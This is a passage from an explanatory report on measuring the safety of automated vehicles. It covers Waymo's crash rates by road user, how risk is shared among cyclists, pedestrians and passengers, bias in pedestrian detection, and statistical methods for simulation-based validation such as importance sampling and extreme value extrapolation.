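No other American operator publishes enough mileage data for a similar comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted ten police-reportable crashes for Amazon's Zoox and 50 for Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. These counts do not show which company was safer, because there are no comparable mileage figures to divide them by.

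Jang compared the kinds of crash each group has, which does not require mileage data. Among fairly severe rear-end crashes, ADS vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is one. Without Waymo, the ADS ratio is 0.14, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. This suggests that other operators' cars also seldom hit the vehicle ahead. The ratio cannot show that they crash less often, because a fleet could have an unusual mix of crashes and still have too many.

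The federal data are easy to misread when comparing operators. Waymo records a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote operator, so a researcher who selects only crashes with no operator gets a sample that is 99.8% Waymo. Tow-away crashes are also a misleading measure of severity, because fleets tow cars that cannot resume automated driving even when the damage is slight.

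### Supervised driver assistance

Crash rates for level 2 systems, in which a person must watch the road throughout, measure the combined performance of the system and the driver. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and the driver corrects 999 of every 1,000 mistakes. The car would crash once every 10 million miles, compared with once every 10,000 miles without the driver.

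Drivers also choose when to switch such a system on, and they can take over when the road gets difficult, so its miles are not a fair sample of driving. Supervision also has its own risks. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the monotony dulls people's attention, and many trust the technology too much. A low crash rate may be good evidence that the driver and the system work well together, but it cannot show that the system would be safe alone. The same applies to an ADS with a test driver on board. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for Waymo's 25 police-reportable crashes under supervision, because Waymo publishes mileage only for driving with nobody in the driver's seat.

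## Testing who bears the risk

Waymo's fleet has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance, but that comparison does not show how the remaining harm is distributed among passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. To find out, analysts have to divide an already small number of injuries by group, and then work out whether the car's preferences caused that distribution.

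### The statistical trolley problem

*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) introduced the idea of a statistical trolley problem. Suppose a car leaves slightly more room for cyclists than for oncoming cars. Almost every pass ends without a collision. But a fleet repeats the manoeuvre so often that some collisions become practically unavoidable, and how the cars divide the room affects who is in them, even though no single pass involves choosing a victim.

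Suppose, using invented numbers, that one setting leads to serious injuries for 12 cyclists and 4 people in cars over a billion passes. If the cars drive 20 centimetres farther left, the figures change to 7 cyclists and 8 people in cars. A designer who makes the change spares five cyclists and injures four other people. Unlike the person at the trolley switch, she has months to decide and will never know who they were.

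Bull bars, the rigid frames fitted to the front of some vehicles, raise a similar problem. They protect the vehicle but make a collision worse for a pedestrian. They make no difference on most trips, so their effect shows up only in injury statistics for many vehicles.

Even a car that simply tries to avoid collisions distributes risk, as Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. If it drives midway between a cyclist and a van, it may be equally likely to hit either, but the cyclist would be hurt much more badly than the van's occupants.

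Krügel and Uhl asked people in Germany where a self-driving car should drive between two other road users. Each person moved the car sideways on a slider with 99 steps. The midpoint gave the lowest chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. When each of the other cars had one occupant, people chose almost exactly the midpoint. Otherwise they tended to move towards the car with fewer people in it, even when they imagined themselves as the self-driving car's passenger and the move raised their own risk.

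Going from equal numbers to five people against one shifted the car by only about nine slider steps, or 13 centimetres if the slider covered the 1.4 metres of free space in the earlier cyclist example. A cyclist got slightly more room than a lone car occupant, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 9% of the time.

Only 1,807 of the 4,104 people surveyed answered both control questions correctly, so the remaining sample may represent the German public less well than the original did. The scenario also made everyone in a collision equally certain to die, which removed cyclists' greater vulnerability, one of the main reasons for protecting them. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) recommends considering how vulnerable road users are, and whether they took on the risk voluntarily and consented to it. By those standards, a cyclist has a stronger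 claim to protection than the passenger who ordered the ride.

### Totals, rates and shares

Total harm can fall even as harm to one group rises. In this invented example, both automated fleets are much safer overall than human drivers.

| Serious injuries per billion miles | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 140 | 50 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| Cyclists | 20 | 25 | 15 |
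| Total | 200 | 100 | 55 |
| Cyclists' share | 10% | 25% | 27% |

Fleet A halves total injuries but injures 25% more cyclists. Fleet B injures fewer people in every group, yet cyclists' share of the harm is even higher than with Fleet A because injuries to car occupants fell the most. A group's share of the harm can therefore rise even when the group is safer, so an analyst has to compare the group's own injury rate with the human benchmark to tell whether it is worse off.

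Shares instead show whether the fleet divides the remaining harm as its designers intended. A preference model contains weights or rankings, not shares, so the designers would have to simulate the model in typical traffic and record the predicted split before looking at the crash data.

### Waymo's record by road user

Waymo publishes separate counts of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The intervals below are exact Poisson intervals based on the counts through June 2026, and they treat the human rates as known.

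| Injury crashes | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| All others | 159 | 823 | 81% | 77% to 84% |

All three groups of vulnerable road users are clearly involved in fewer crashes per mile with Waymo's vehicles than with human drivers. Even without Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes, the smallest reductions compatible with the counts would still be 77% for pedestrians, 61% for cyclists and 46% for motorcyclists.

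The intervals are too wide to rank the groups, though. Waymo's true rate of pedestrian injury crashes could be from 3% to 16% of the human rate. Motorcyclists seem to have gained less than pedestrians, but even if both groups had gained equally, the 15 crashes would split at least this unfavourably for motorcyclists about 7% of the time.

Airbags allow a rough comparison between people in Waymo's cars and people in other vehicles. In 67 crashes, airbags deployed only in another vehicle, compared with about 149 expected. That is a reduction of roughly half, while deployments in the Waymo car itself fell by 95%. (The first figure is approximate because Waymo gives no own-car comparison for Atlanta.)

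Much of the difference probably comes from how other drivers behave, so it does not show that the planner favours its passengers. Waymo's cars are usually the ones struck in rear-end crashes, and these crashes are more likely to set off the airbags of the car behind.

Waymo's record of serious injuries is almost useless for testing who bears the risk, because Waymo does not break down its three serious-injury crashes by road user. Even if it did, and one of the three had injured a pedestrian, the 95% interval for pedestrians' share would run from 1% to 91%.

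### How many injuries a test needs

Suppose the designers intended people outside the vehicle to bear 30% of serious injuries, and the true share is 40%. With an intended share *p₀* and a true share *p₁*, the number of injuries needed to detect the difference is:

n = ((1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.842 is again for 80% power. Here the calculation is:

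n = ((0.898 + 0.412) / 0.1)² ≈ 172 serious injuries

To get the distance, divide by the injury rate. Waymo's three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles are 0.011 per million miles. If each crash seriously injures one person, the distances are:

| Injuries counted | Rate per million miles | Distance for 172 injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, at Waymo's rate | 0.011 | 15.6 billion miles |
| Serious, at the human rate | 0.21 | 820 million miles |
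| Any severity, at Waymo's rate | 0.67 | 255 million miles |

The top figure is 57 times the distance the fleet had driven by June 2026. It is also very uncertain, because a rate based on three crashes is compatible with anything from 5 to 75 billion miles. The safer a fleet is, the longer it takes to show that it divides the remaining harm as intended. Smaller differences take even longer to detect, and finding that the true share is 35% instead of 40% would take 676 serious injuries, or about 61 billion miles at Waymo's rate.

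Waymo's 183 crashes would already be just enough for the original test if it included injuries of any severity, but Waymo points out that the federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt at each level. Researchers could look for the missing details in the written accounts, but the operators who write them sometimes leave out the injury altogether. Jang found at least 18 such omissions among 241 crashes with a recorded injury.

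Better crash reports would help this test of shares more than extra driving would. Like Jang's comparison of crash types, the test needs no mileage data, so regulators could apply it to every operator. Each report would need to state who was injured, how badly, and whether that person was inside the automated vehicle.

### False alarms across groups and cities

Testing many groups and cities raises the chance of a false alarm, as does checking the same data repeatedly. For *k* independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

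| Comparisons | Tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One group in one city | 1 | 5% |
| Four groups in one city | 4 | 19% |
| Four groups in five cities | 20 | 64% |
| The same at three levels of severity | 60 | 95% |

If an analyst runs 60 comparisons and publishes the most alarming one, that result is weak evidence of unfairness. Finding no alarming differences does not show that the risk is distributed fairly either, because most of these tests would have too few injuries to detect even a large difference.

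The simplest remedy is again to divide the 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With 20 tests, each result has to be significant at the 0.25% level, which raises the number of injuries needed from 172 to 323 for every group in every city. The correction protects the company from false accusations, but it makes real harm to a small group easier to miss.

A regulator can reduce this conflict by working in two stages. She screens all the comparisons at the 5% level, then retests only those that raised an alarm, using crashes that happen afterwards. A false alarm has only a 2.5% chance of recurring in the same direction. But people may get hurt while she waits for the new data, so it makes sense to examine the car's behaviour around the group in the meantime.

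### Why outcomes do not reveal the weights

Even a very precise measurement of who gets hurt would not show how much weight the planner gives each person, because the mix of injuries also depends on where the cars drive and who is on board. Suppose a fleet that always carries passengers seriously injures 50 people inside its cars and 50 outside over some distance. If half of those miles were driven empty and nothing else changed, injuries inside would fall to 25, and the share of injuries borne by people outside would rise from 50% to 67%. This concern is realistic, since Jang found no passenger on board in 52% of driverless crashes.

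Other people's behaviour matters too. In Jang's sample, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. In those stationary cases, the planner may have stopped the vehicle in a bad place, but it was not setting the clearance as the other vehicle passed.

A more basic difficulty is that different weights can produce identical driving. A planner typically multiplies a weight by an estimate of harm, and only the product affects its choice. Suppose one planner gives a cyclist's injury a weight of 1 and estimates a 60% chance that a collision would injure her. Another gives it a weight of 2 and estimates a 30% chance. The product is 0.6 for both, so if they are otherwise the same, they will choose the same trajectory every time. The second planner gives her injury more weight but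 underestimates its probability, and no amount of crash data could distinguish it from the first.

Caps and rules also make it harder to infer the weights from the car's choices. If a cap on individual risk rules out every trajectory but one, the car follows that one whatever its weights are.

### Whom the sensors miss

Perception errors can also give a group less protection than the weights are meant to provide. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern tested for this in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), using street images with pedestrians' skin tone labelled by hand. Standard detection software was on average about five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin, and neither the time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians explained the gap.

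More recent work points to age as the larger problem. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images and found that the miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. An earlier version, from 2023, also reported a 7.5-point gap between pedestrians with light and dark skin.

These tests used research software on single camera images, so they do not measure how often a commercial vehicle fails to detect a person. Many automated vehicles also use radar and laser scanners, which should reduce differences due to skin tone. These sensors may do less to reduce differences due to age, because a child is a smaller target for any sensor.

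A car also gets many chances to detect the same person, which can lower the overall risk but increase the relative difference in risk between people. Suppose a detector misses an adult in 20% of images and a child in 40%, and takes ten images a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person for the whole second is 1 in 10 million for the adult and about 1 in 10,000 for the child, a thousandfold difference. If the cause of a miss persists across images, for example because a parked car half hides the child, the misses are not independent and the risk to the child is much higher.

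Seven pedestrian injury crashes are too few to reveal such a difference in Waymo's fleet. Comparing how well the vehicles detect children and adults at the same distances and in the same light would not require any crashes.

### Clearance and speed

Some evidence about risk sharing accumulates much faster than injuries do. Every pass of a cyclist yields a measurement of clearance and speed. Suppose the designers intended an average clearance of 1.5 metres, and individual passes vary with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres. To detect an average that is 5 centimetres too small, with the same error rates as before, they need:

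((1.96 + 0.842) × 30 / 5)² ≈ 283 passes

A large fleet might collect 283 passes in a day. They should come from many different streets, because passes on one narrow road are weak evidence about the rest of the city.

The method assumes that clearance is a good guide to danger, but average clearance can be misleading. If clearances follow a bell curve around 1.5 metres with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, about 0.6% of passes are closer than 75 centimetres. With the same average and a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, these passes are 70 times rarer. Speed also matters, since a wide pass at 60 km/h may be more dangerous than a closer one at 20 km/h.

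To measure how the car shares risk, analysts also need to know how much room it left for oncoming traffic. A generous gap to the cyclist could mean that the road was wide, or that the car left the oncoming driver little room. Standard safety tests do not cover this well. Suryana and colleagues note that the UN's reference models of a careful driver deal with situations such as another car cutting in, where everybody benefits if the automated car responds well. When the car passes a cyclist in traffic, however, giving one person more room may leave less for someone else.

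Another weakness of the car's own logs is that they omit any cyclist the sensors missed. Roadside cameras or drones can check for this.

### Near misses

Near misses, such as two road users crossing the same point less than a second apart, are also much more common than injuries. Using them to compare risk between groups assumes that a near miss is equally likely to lead to an injury in every group, which is false. If one in 1,000 near misses with cyclists led to a serious injury, and one in 10,000 with cars, a fleet with equal numbers of near misses with each would seriously injure ten times as many cyclists as people in cars.

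Analysts therefore need crash data to estimate a separate conversion rate for each group. Extreme value methods can extrapolate from near misses to crashes, but crash severity still differs between groups. Near misses are more useful for comparing two software versions around the same group, because the conversion rate is then more likely to stay constant.

### Replaying encounters with different weights

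The developer can test directly whether the weights are responsible by running the planner on recorded encounters, changing one weight, and running it again on the same encounters. Exposure and perception stay the same, so any difference in the planned trajectory comes from the change in weight.

Suppose that doubling the weight on cyclists' injuries changes the trajectory in 300 of 10,000 recorded passes, giving the cyclist more room in 240 and less in 60. The weight then matters in 3% of passes, mostly in the intended direction, and the 60 exceptions are worth examining. If doubling the weight changes nothing, some other part of the planner must determine how much room the cyclist gets.

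Tolksdorf and colleagues used much the same design to compare their egoistic, altruistic and collective planners. They recorded all three risk costs in every run, including the two that the planner was not minimising, so they could see whose calculated risk rose when someone else's fell.

Replay, like that simulation, assumes that other road users would not react to the change. A real cyclist might move over when a car comes close. The developer can add a model of the cyclist's reactions, but the result then depends on that model. A car with different weights would also have had different encounters, which the recordings cannot include. If the replay scores risk with the planner's own harm estimates, it will repeat any errors in them.

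### Inspecting the cost function

An inspector can read the cost function without any driving and see whether it counts people outside the vehicle, whether it uses a forbidden characteristic such as age, and how much weight it gives one person's risk relative to another's. She can find a missing term in an afternoon, while detecting the omission from injuries might take billions of miles of driving.

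Besides the list of weights, she needs the harm estimates, the range of each attribute, and any caps or rules that override the total. The two planners with the same cost of 0.6 per collision show why the harm estimates are necessary. She must also be sure that the cars run the code she reads. If an end-to-end driving model has no cost function to read, she has to rely on replaying encounters and measuring how the cars drive.

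## Adding evidence from simulation and rare-event sampling

Replaying recorded encounters shows how a planner would handle them, but few come close to a serious crash. A simulator can create millions of new scenes without endangering anyone. Measuring a small risk still takes a surprisingly large number of scenes, and the results depend on how well the simulator models roads, vehicles and people.

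### The cost of plain simulation

In plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws scenes at random with the same frequencies as real traffic and runs the driving software in each. The estimated crash probability is the share of runs that end in a crash. If the true probability is *p* and there are *n* runs, the typical chance error, as a fraction of *p*, is:

relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np)

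Since *np* is the expected number of crashes, reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 crashes. If *p* is one in a million, that means 100 million runs. With 30 seconds of driving per run and a simulator that works in real time, this would take 95 years on one computer, or five weeks on 1,000. The runs would have to be repeated for every software update. Under the Poisson model, road testing is slow for the same reason, though adding computers is easier than adding cars.

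### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes crashes common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of scene *x* in real traffic, and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. The crash probability is the sum of P(x) over all scenes that end in a crash, and multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) = Σ q(x) × P(x)/q(x)

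The right-hand side is an average over scenes drawn from *q*, in which each crash counts as the likelihood ratio P(x)/q(x) instead of 1. A crash scene that the tester draws 1,000 times too often counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is correct on average as long as *q* gives every possible crash scene some chance of appearing.

Suppose a car passing a cyclist crashes only if she swerves and the oncoming driver drifts over the centre line during the same pass. Each happens in one pass in 1,000, independently, so *p* is one in a million. The tester raises both probabilities to one half. A quarter of the runs then end in a crash, and each crash has a likelihood ratio of:

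(0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 4 in a million

If 75 of 300 runs crash and each crash has a weight of 4 in a million, the estimated crash probability is 75 × 0.000004 / 300, or one in a million, with a relative standard error of 10%. Ordinary random sampling would need about 100 million runs to reach the same precision.

The likelihood-ratio correction is essential. In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) trained a simulated pedestrian to provoke unsafe situations, and took the share of successful runs as the probability that the vehicle meets its specification. Without this correction, that share mostly reflects how hard the tests were. In the cyclist example, the same method would give a crash probability of 25%.

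### A confident wrong answer

Suppose the car in the example also hits anyone who runs out from behind a parked van, which happens in five passes per million. The true crash probability is now six in a million. The tester hasn't thought of this danger, so people run out at the natural rate in her simulation, and 99.85% of 300-run experiments contain no such case. In those experiments she estimates the crash probability at about one in a million, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million, and she can't tell from her data that she has missed five sixths of the risk.

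Her method is still correct on average, but that doesn't make it useful. About one experiment in 2,700 includes a run in which someone runs out while the cyclist and the oncoming driver behave normally. That run has a likelihood ratio of about 4, because the tester made normal behaviour rarer than it is, and her estimate jumps to 1.3%, more than 2,000 times too high.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this can happen in a simple general case, where a variable with a bell-shaped distribution is dangerous at both extremes and the tester samples around only one. The estimate very probably comes out close to the risk at that extreme alone, yet the measured error looks acceptable. Their method trains a neural network to enclose all the dangerous scenes, then estimates an upper limit on the risk. That limit is guaranteed only if making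 a scene more extreme never makes it safer. This is often untrue in traffic, where a pedestrian who runs faster may get across in time.

Testers often check an estimate by calculating its variance from the same runs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that an estimate can pass this check after far too few runs. They also showed that the number of runs needed is roughly e^D, where *D* measures how far the sampling distribution is from the distribution of real crash scenes. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines this into a necessary and sufficient condition. Both results are hard to apply because calculating *D* requires knowing how the car crashes, which is what the tester is trying to find out.

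### Accelerated testing since 2023

The best-known demonstration is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). Its simulated drivers behave naturally most of the time. At selected moments, a neural network raises the probability that one of them cuts in or brakes, and the software records the likelihood ratio. Critical moments are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train the network, so the researchers deleted the uneventful moments from the training data. In one experiment, these made up 99.3% of all time steps.

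The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. For the last two rows, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on a test track among virtual vehicles.

| Setting | Plain testing | Accelerated testing |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
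| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

On the 400-metre highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common as in natural traffic, but testing was only 2,100 times as fast. The likelihood ratios varied greatly between crashes, so a few heavily weighted crashes strongly influenced the estimate.

Feng and colleagues also got a confident but wrong estimate. When they trained the network only on data from its own current behaviour, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They found the error by comparing the result with 234 million plain simulations. A tester whose car is much safer would need too many simulations to make that comparison.

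Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed this kind of test for independent assessors in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), and tried it on a newer version of Autoware. From about 3,500 simulated laps of a test town, they estimated a rate of one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Plain simulation could have measured such a high rate to within 10% in about 33,000 miles, so the list of faults was the more valuable result. In one, the car froze in a roundabout after another vehicle edged towards it, but only when the two were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed this fault after the team reported it.

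The test gave the software the true position of every object, so the crash rate does not reflect objects the sensors would have missed. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the developers adjust how often simulated human drivers make each kind of error until the crash frequencies match the statistics. The simulated drivers' rate of 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records, therefore shows that the tuning worked, but it is weak evidence that these drivers would react realistically to an automated car.

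Failures are harder to find in commercial software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested an automated truck whose planner ranks paths by a hierarchy of rules. In their test, a car cut in ahead of the truck while the researchers added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
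|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning that seeks likely collisions | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model trained on the most dangerous errors | 300 | 3.1% |

The reinforcement learning method found collisions very efficiently, but nearly all of them followed one pattern. The diffusion model found fewer, but they were more varied and arose from more plausible errors. By the researchers' measure, the truck could not have avoided four of the diffusion model's nine collisions by braking, and the planner was at fault in the other five. Neither method's collision percentage estimates the truck's crash rate, because the researchers did not reweight the collisions to reflect their natural frequencies. They also assumed an upper limit for the sensor errors instead of measuring them. The results can help engineers find faults, but they cannot show that an acceptance criterion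 has been met.

Another approach, subset simulation, reaches a rare event in steps. For example, one pass in ten might leave less than a metre of clearance, and one in ten of those might leave less than 80 centimetres. Six such steps lead to an event with a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs per step, the relative standard error is about 23%. Plain simulation would need 19 million runs to match that. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, found that practitioners already use similar methods but struggle when a scenario has many variables. Like importance sampling, subset simulation can miss a separate cause of crashes.

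### Scenarios nobody has listed

Scenario-based testing divides driving into types of situation, such as passing a cyclist on a two-way road, and varies the speeds and distances within each. To turn the results into a crash rate, the tester adds up:

crashes per hour = Σ (occurrences of the scenario per hour) × (chance of a crash when it occurs)

The sum leaves out any scenario missing from the list. Suppose there are 1,000 unusual types of scenario, each occurring once per million kilometres on average. A fleet that records a million kilometres will miss any particular type with a probability of e⁻¹, or 37%, so its data will lack about 370 of them. Together, the missing types occur about once every 2,700 kilometres. After three million kilometres, about 50 types are still missing, and a car will encounter one of them about once every 20,000 kilometres.

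Researchers have devised measures of how completely a set of scenarios covers a data set or an operational design domain, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for how much coverage is enough. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 14 hand-picked driving skills covered crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in one Michigan county. Crash records also describe the mistakes of human drivers. Poddey and colleagues point out that the relevant features of a scene depend on the vehicle, since metal structures may confuse a car with radar but make no difference to one without it. A list drawn up for one vehicle may therefore omit the most dangerous scenes for another.

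How often each scenario occurs is also uncertain. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring what share of the scenario space is dangerous, without estimating these frequencies. This avoids collecting huge amounts of traffic data, but it effectively treats all parts of the space as equally common. A car that fails in five very rare situations would then look worse than one that fails in a single situation it meets every day.

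### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory estimates the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. For crashes, the analyst chooses a measure of closeness, such as clearance or the time left before a collision, and keeps only the cases beyond a threshold. She then fits a curve to these cases and extends it to contact. For clearance, the usual curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, gives:

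P(contact, given a close pass) = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here *d* is the distance from the threshold to contact, σ sets how quickly closer passes become rarer, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−d/σ).

Suppose 100 of 100,000 passes leave a cyclist less than 50 centimetres of clearance, so *d* is 50 centimetres, and the fitted σ is 8 centimetres. The predicted number of contacts then depends heavily on ξ.

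| ξ | Contacts per million passes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.8 |
| 0 | 1.9 |
| −0.1 | 0.05 |
| −0.2 | None possible |

With 100 close passes, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so if the best estimate is zero, the data are compatible with every row of the table.

The method works better with more data, and it has had some success. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies of ordinary driving in which its predicted collision rates agreed with accident statistics, using far less driving distance than a test that counts collisions. However, the predictions depended strongly on the chosen measure of closeness. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports a recent application to automated vehicles' own sensor data from San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies the method to simulated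 traffic.

Extending the curve to contact assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses, with the same causes. That may be reasonable for a human driver who misjudges gaps. An automated car might have near misses because it brakes a little late, but crash because it never detected the cyclist. If it fails to detect one cyclist in 100,000 and hits a fifth of the undetected ones, it causes two contacts per million passes, however much room it gives the others.

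An analyst can check the assumption by sorting near misses and minor collisions by cause. If failing to detect cyclists causes many of the collisions but almost none of the near misses, she needs a separate estimate for those collisions. She can also fit the curve to moderately close passes and see whether it predicts the number of very close ones, although this second check cannot reveal a cause that appears only in crashes.

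### Correcting the simulator with real driving

A small set of real tests can correct the results of a large set of simulated ones if testers also simulate the real tests. Suppose the average clearance is 1.40 metres in 100 real passes and 1.50 metres in simulations of the same passes. The simulator therefore overstates clearance by 10 centimetres on average in these passes. If the average over 10,000 other simulated passes is 1.45 metres, subtracting the 10 centimetres gives a corrected average of 1.35 metres.

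Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a general version of this correction, the method of control variates:

estimate = real average − β × (simulated average for the same scenes − simulated average for the additional scenes)

The coefficient β determines how much the simulation counts, and the example used β = 1. With the best β, *n* real tests and *k* additional simulations, the variance of the estimate is:

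(variance of one real test / n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

The saving in real data depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results. Luo and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest vehicle in 138 events at real intersections and added 781 simulated events. The correlation was 0.995 and the variance fell by 82.9%, so the combined estimate of the average distance was as precise as one from 807 real events alone. That correlation may be unusually high, because the simulator reconstructed scenes the car had already driven and used the same driving policy.

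More simulation cannot make up for a weak correlation between simulated and real results. Even with unlimited simulation runs, each real test provides only as much information as 1/(1 − ρ²) real tests would without simulation, where ρ is that correlation.

| Correlation | Most that one real test can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1.2 tests |
| 0.8 | 2.8 tests |
| 0.9 | 5.3 tests |
| 0.995 | 100 tests |

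For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, so the simulator hardly helped. Training a model to predict real results from simulated ones raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used up some of the real tests, and the variance fell by only 6%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes a similar correction with prediction-powered inference, a method first developed to combine experimental data with machine-learning predictions. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) notes that all such corrections depend on the simulator's fidelity, so cheaper simulation does not improve accuracy proportionally.

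These methods work well for averages such as mean clearance, but much less well for rare crashes. If 1,000 paired passes contain no crash, real or simulated, the correction is zero, even though the simulator's crash rate might be ten times too low. Luo and colleagues leave such tail risks to future work.

### When the simulator shares the planner's assumptions

As with replay, a simulator that shares the planner's assumptions about injuries or people's behaviour will repeat any errors in them, so the vehicle can score well despite those errors.

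Injury curves are the clearest case. In an invented example, a planner and a simulator both use an injury rate of 30% for the cyclist in a collision and 15% for the oncoming driver, but the cyclist's true rate is 60%. The planner chooses between a close pass and a wide pass. The close pass leads to four collisions per million with the cyclist and one with the oncoming car, while the wide pass leads to two with the cyclist and six with the car.

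| Expected injuries per million passes | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| With the shared injury curve | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| With the true injury risk | 2.55 | 2.10 |

The planner chooses the close pass, which causes 10% fewer injuries in simulation but 21% more on the road, nearly all of them to the cyclist. Simulating more passes would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. The regulator could make the same error when it uses simulation to search for acceptable weights.

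Models of simulated road users also encode preferences. A common kind of driver model selects the action that maximises a weighted sum of speed, lane keeping and distance from other vehicles. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) compared one such model with real highway traffic and found that it chose the correct kind of manoeuvre in only 40% of predictions. If simulated cyclists always move aside when a car comes close, a planner that crowds them will look safe and efficient. This builds in the ethical position that cyclists are responsible for giving way, perhaps without anyone intending it.

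*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies unrealistic behaviour, movement and scenario frequencies as biases in existing crash simulations. It uses records of real crashes to guide simulated road users, which should make dangerous scenes more realistic. However, records of crashes between human drivers may not show how people will behave around automated cars.

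Scenario frequencies determine how much each group's safety counts in the total. Suppose an update prevents two injuries per million passes of adult cyclists but causes ten more per million passes of child cyclists. If children make up 10% of the simulated cyclists, total injuries fall by 0.8 per million passes. If they make up 30%, as they might on streets near a school, injuries rise by 1.6. Importance sampling does not correct errors in these frequencies, because its likelihood ratios reweight the results to the frequencies the tester assumed.

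A tester can reduce the problem by scoring the planner with injury curves and road-user models that its developers did not use, and by reporting results separately for each group. She can also vary the assumptions and see whether the planner still meets its criteria. She can check some assumptions directly against real driving, such as how often cyclists move aside when a car approaches. Injury curves are harder to check because the evidence comes from collisions in which people were hurt.
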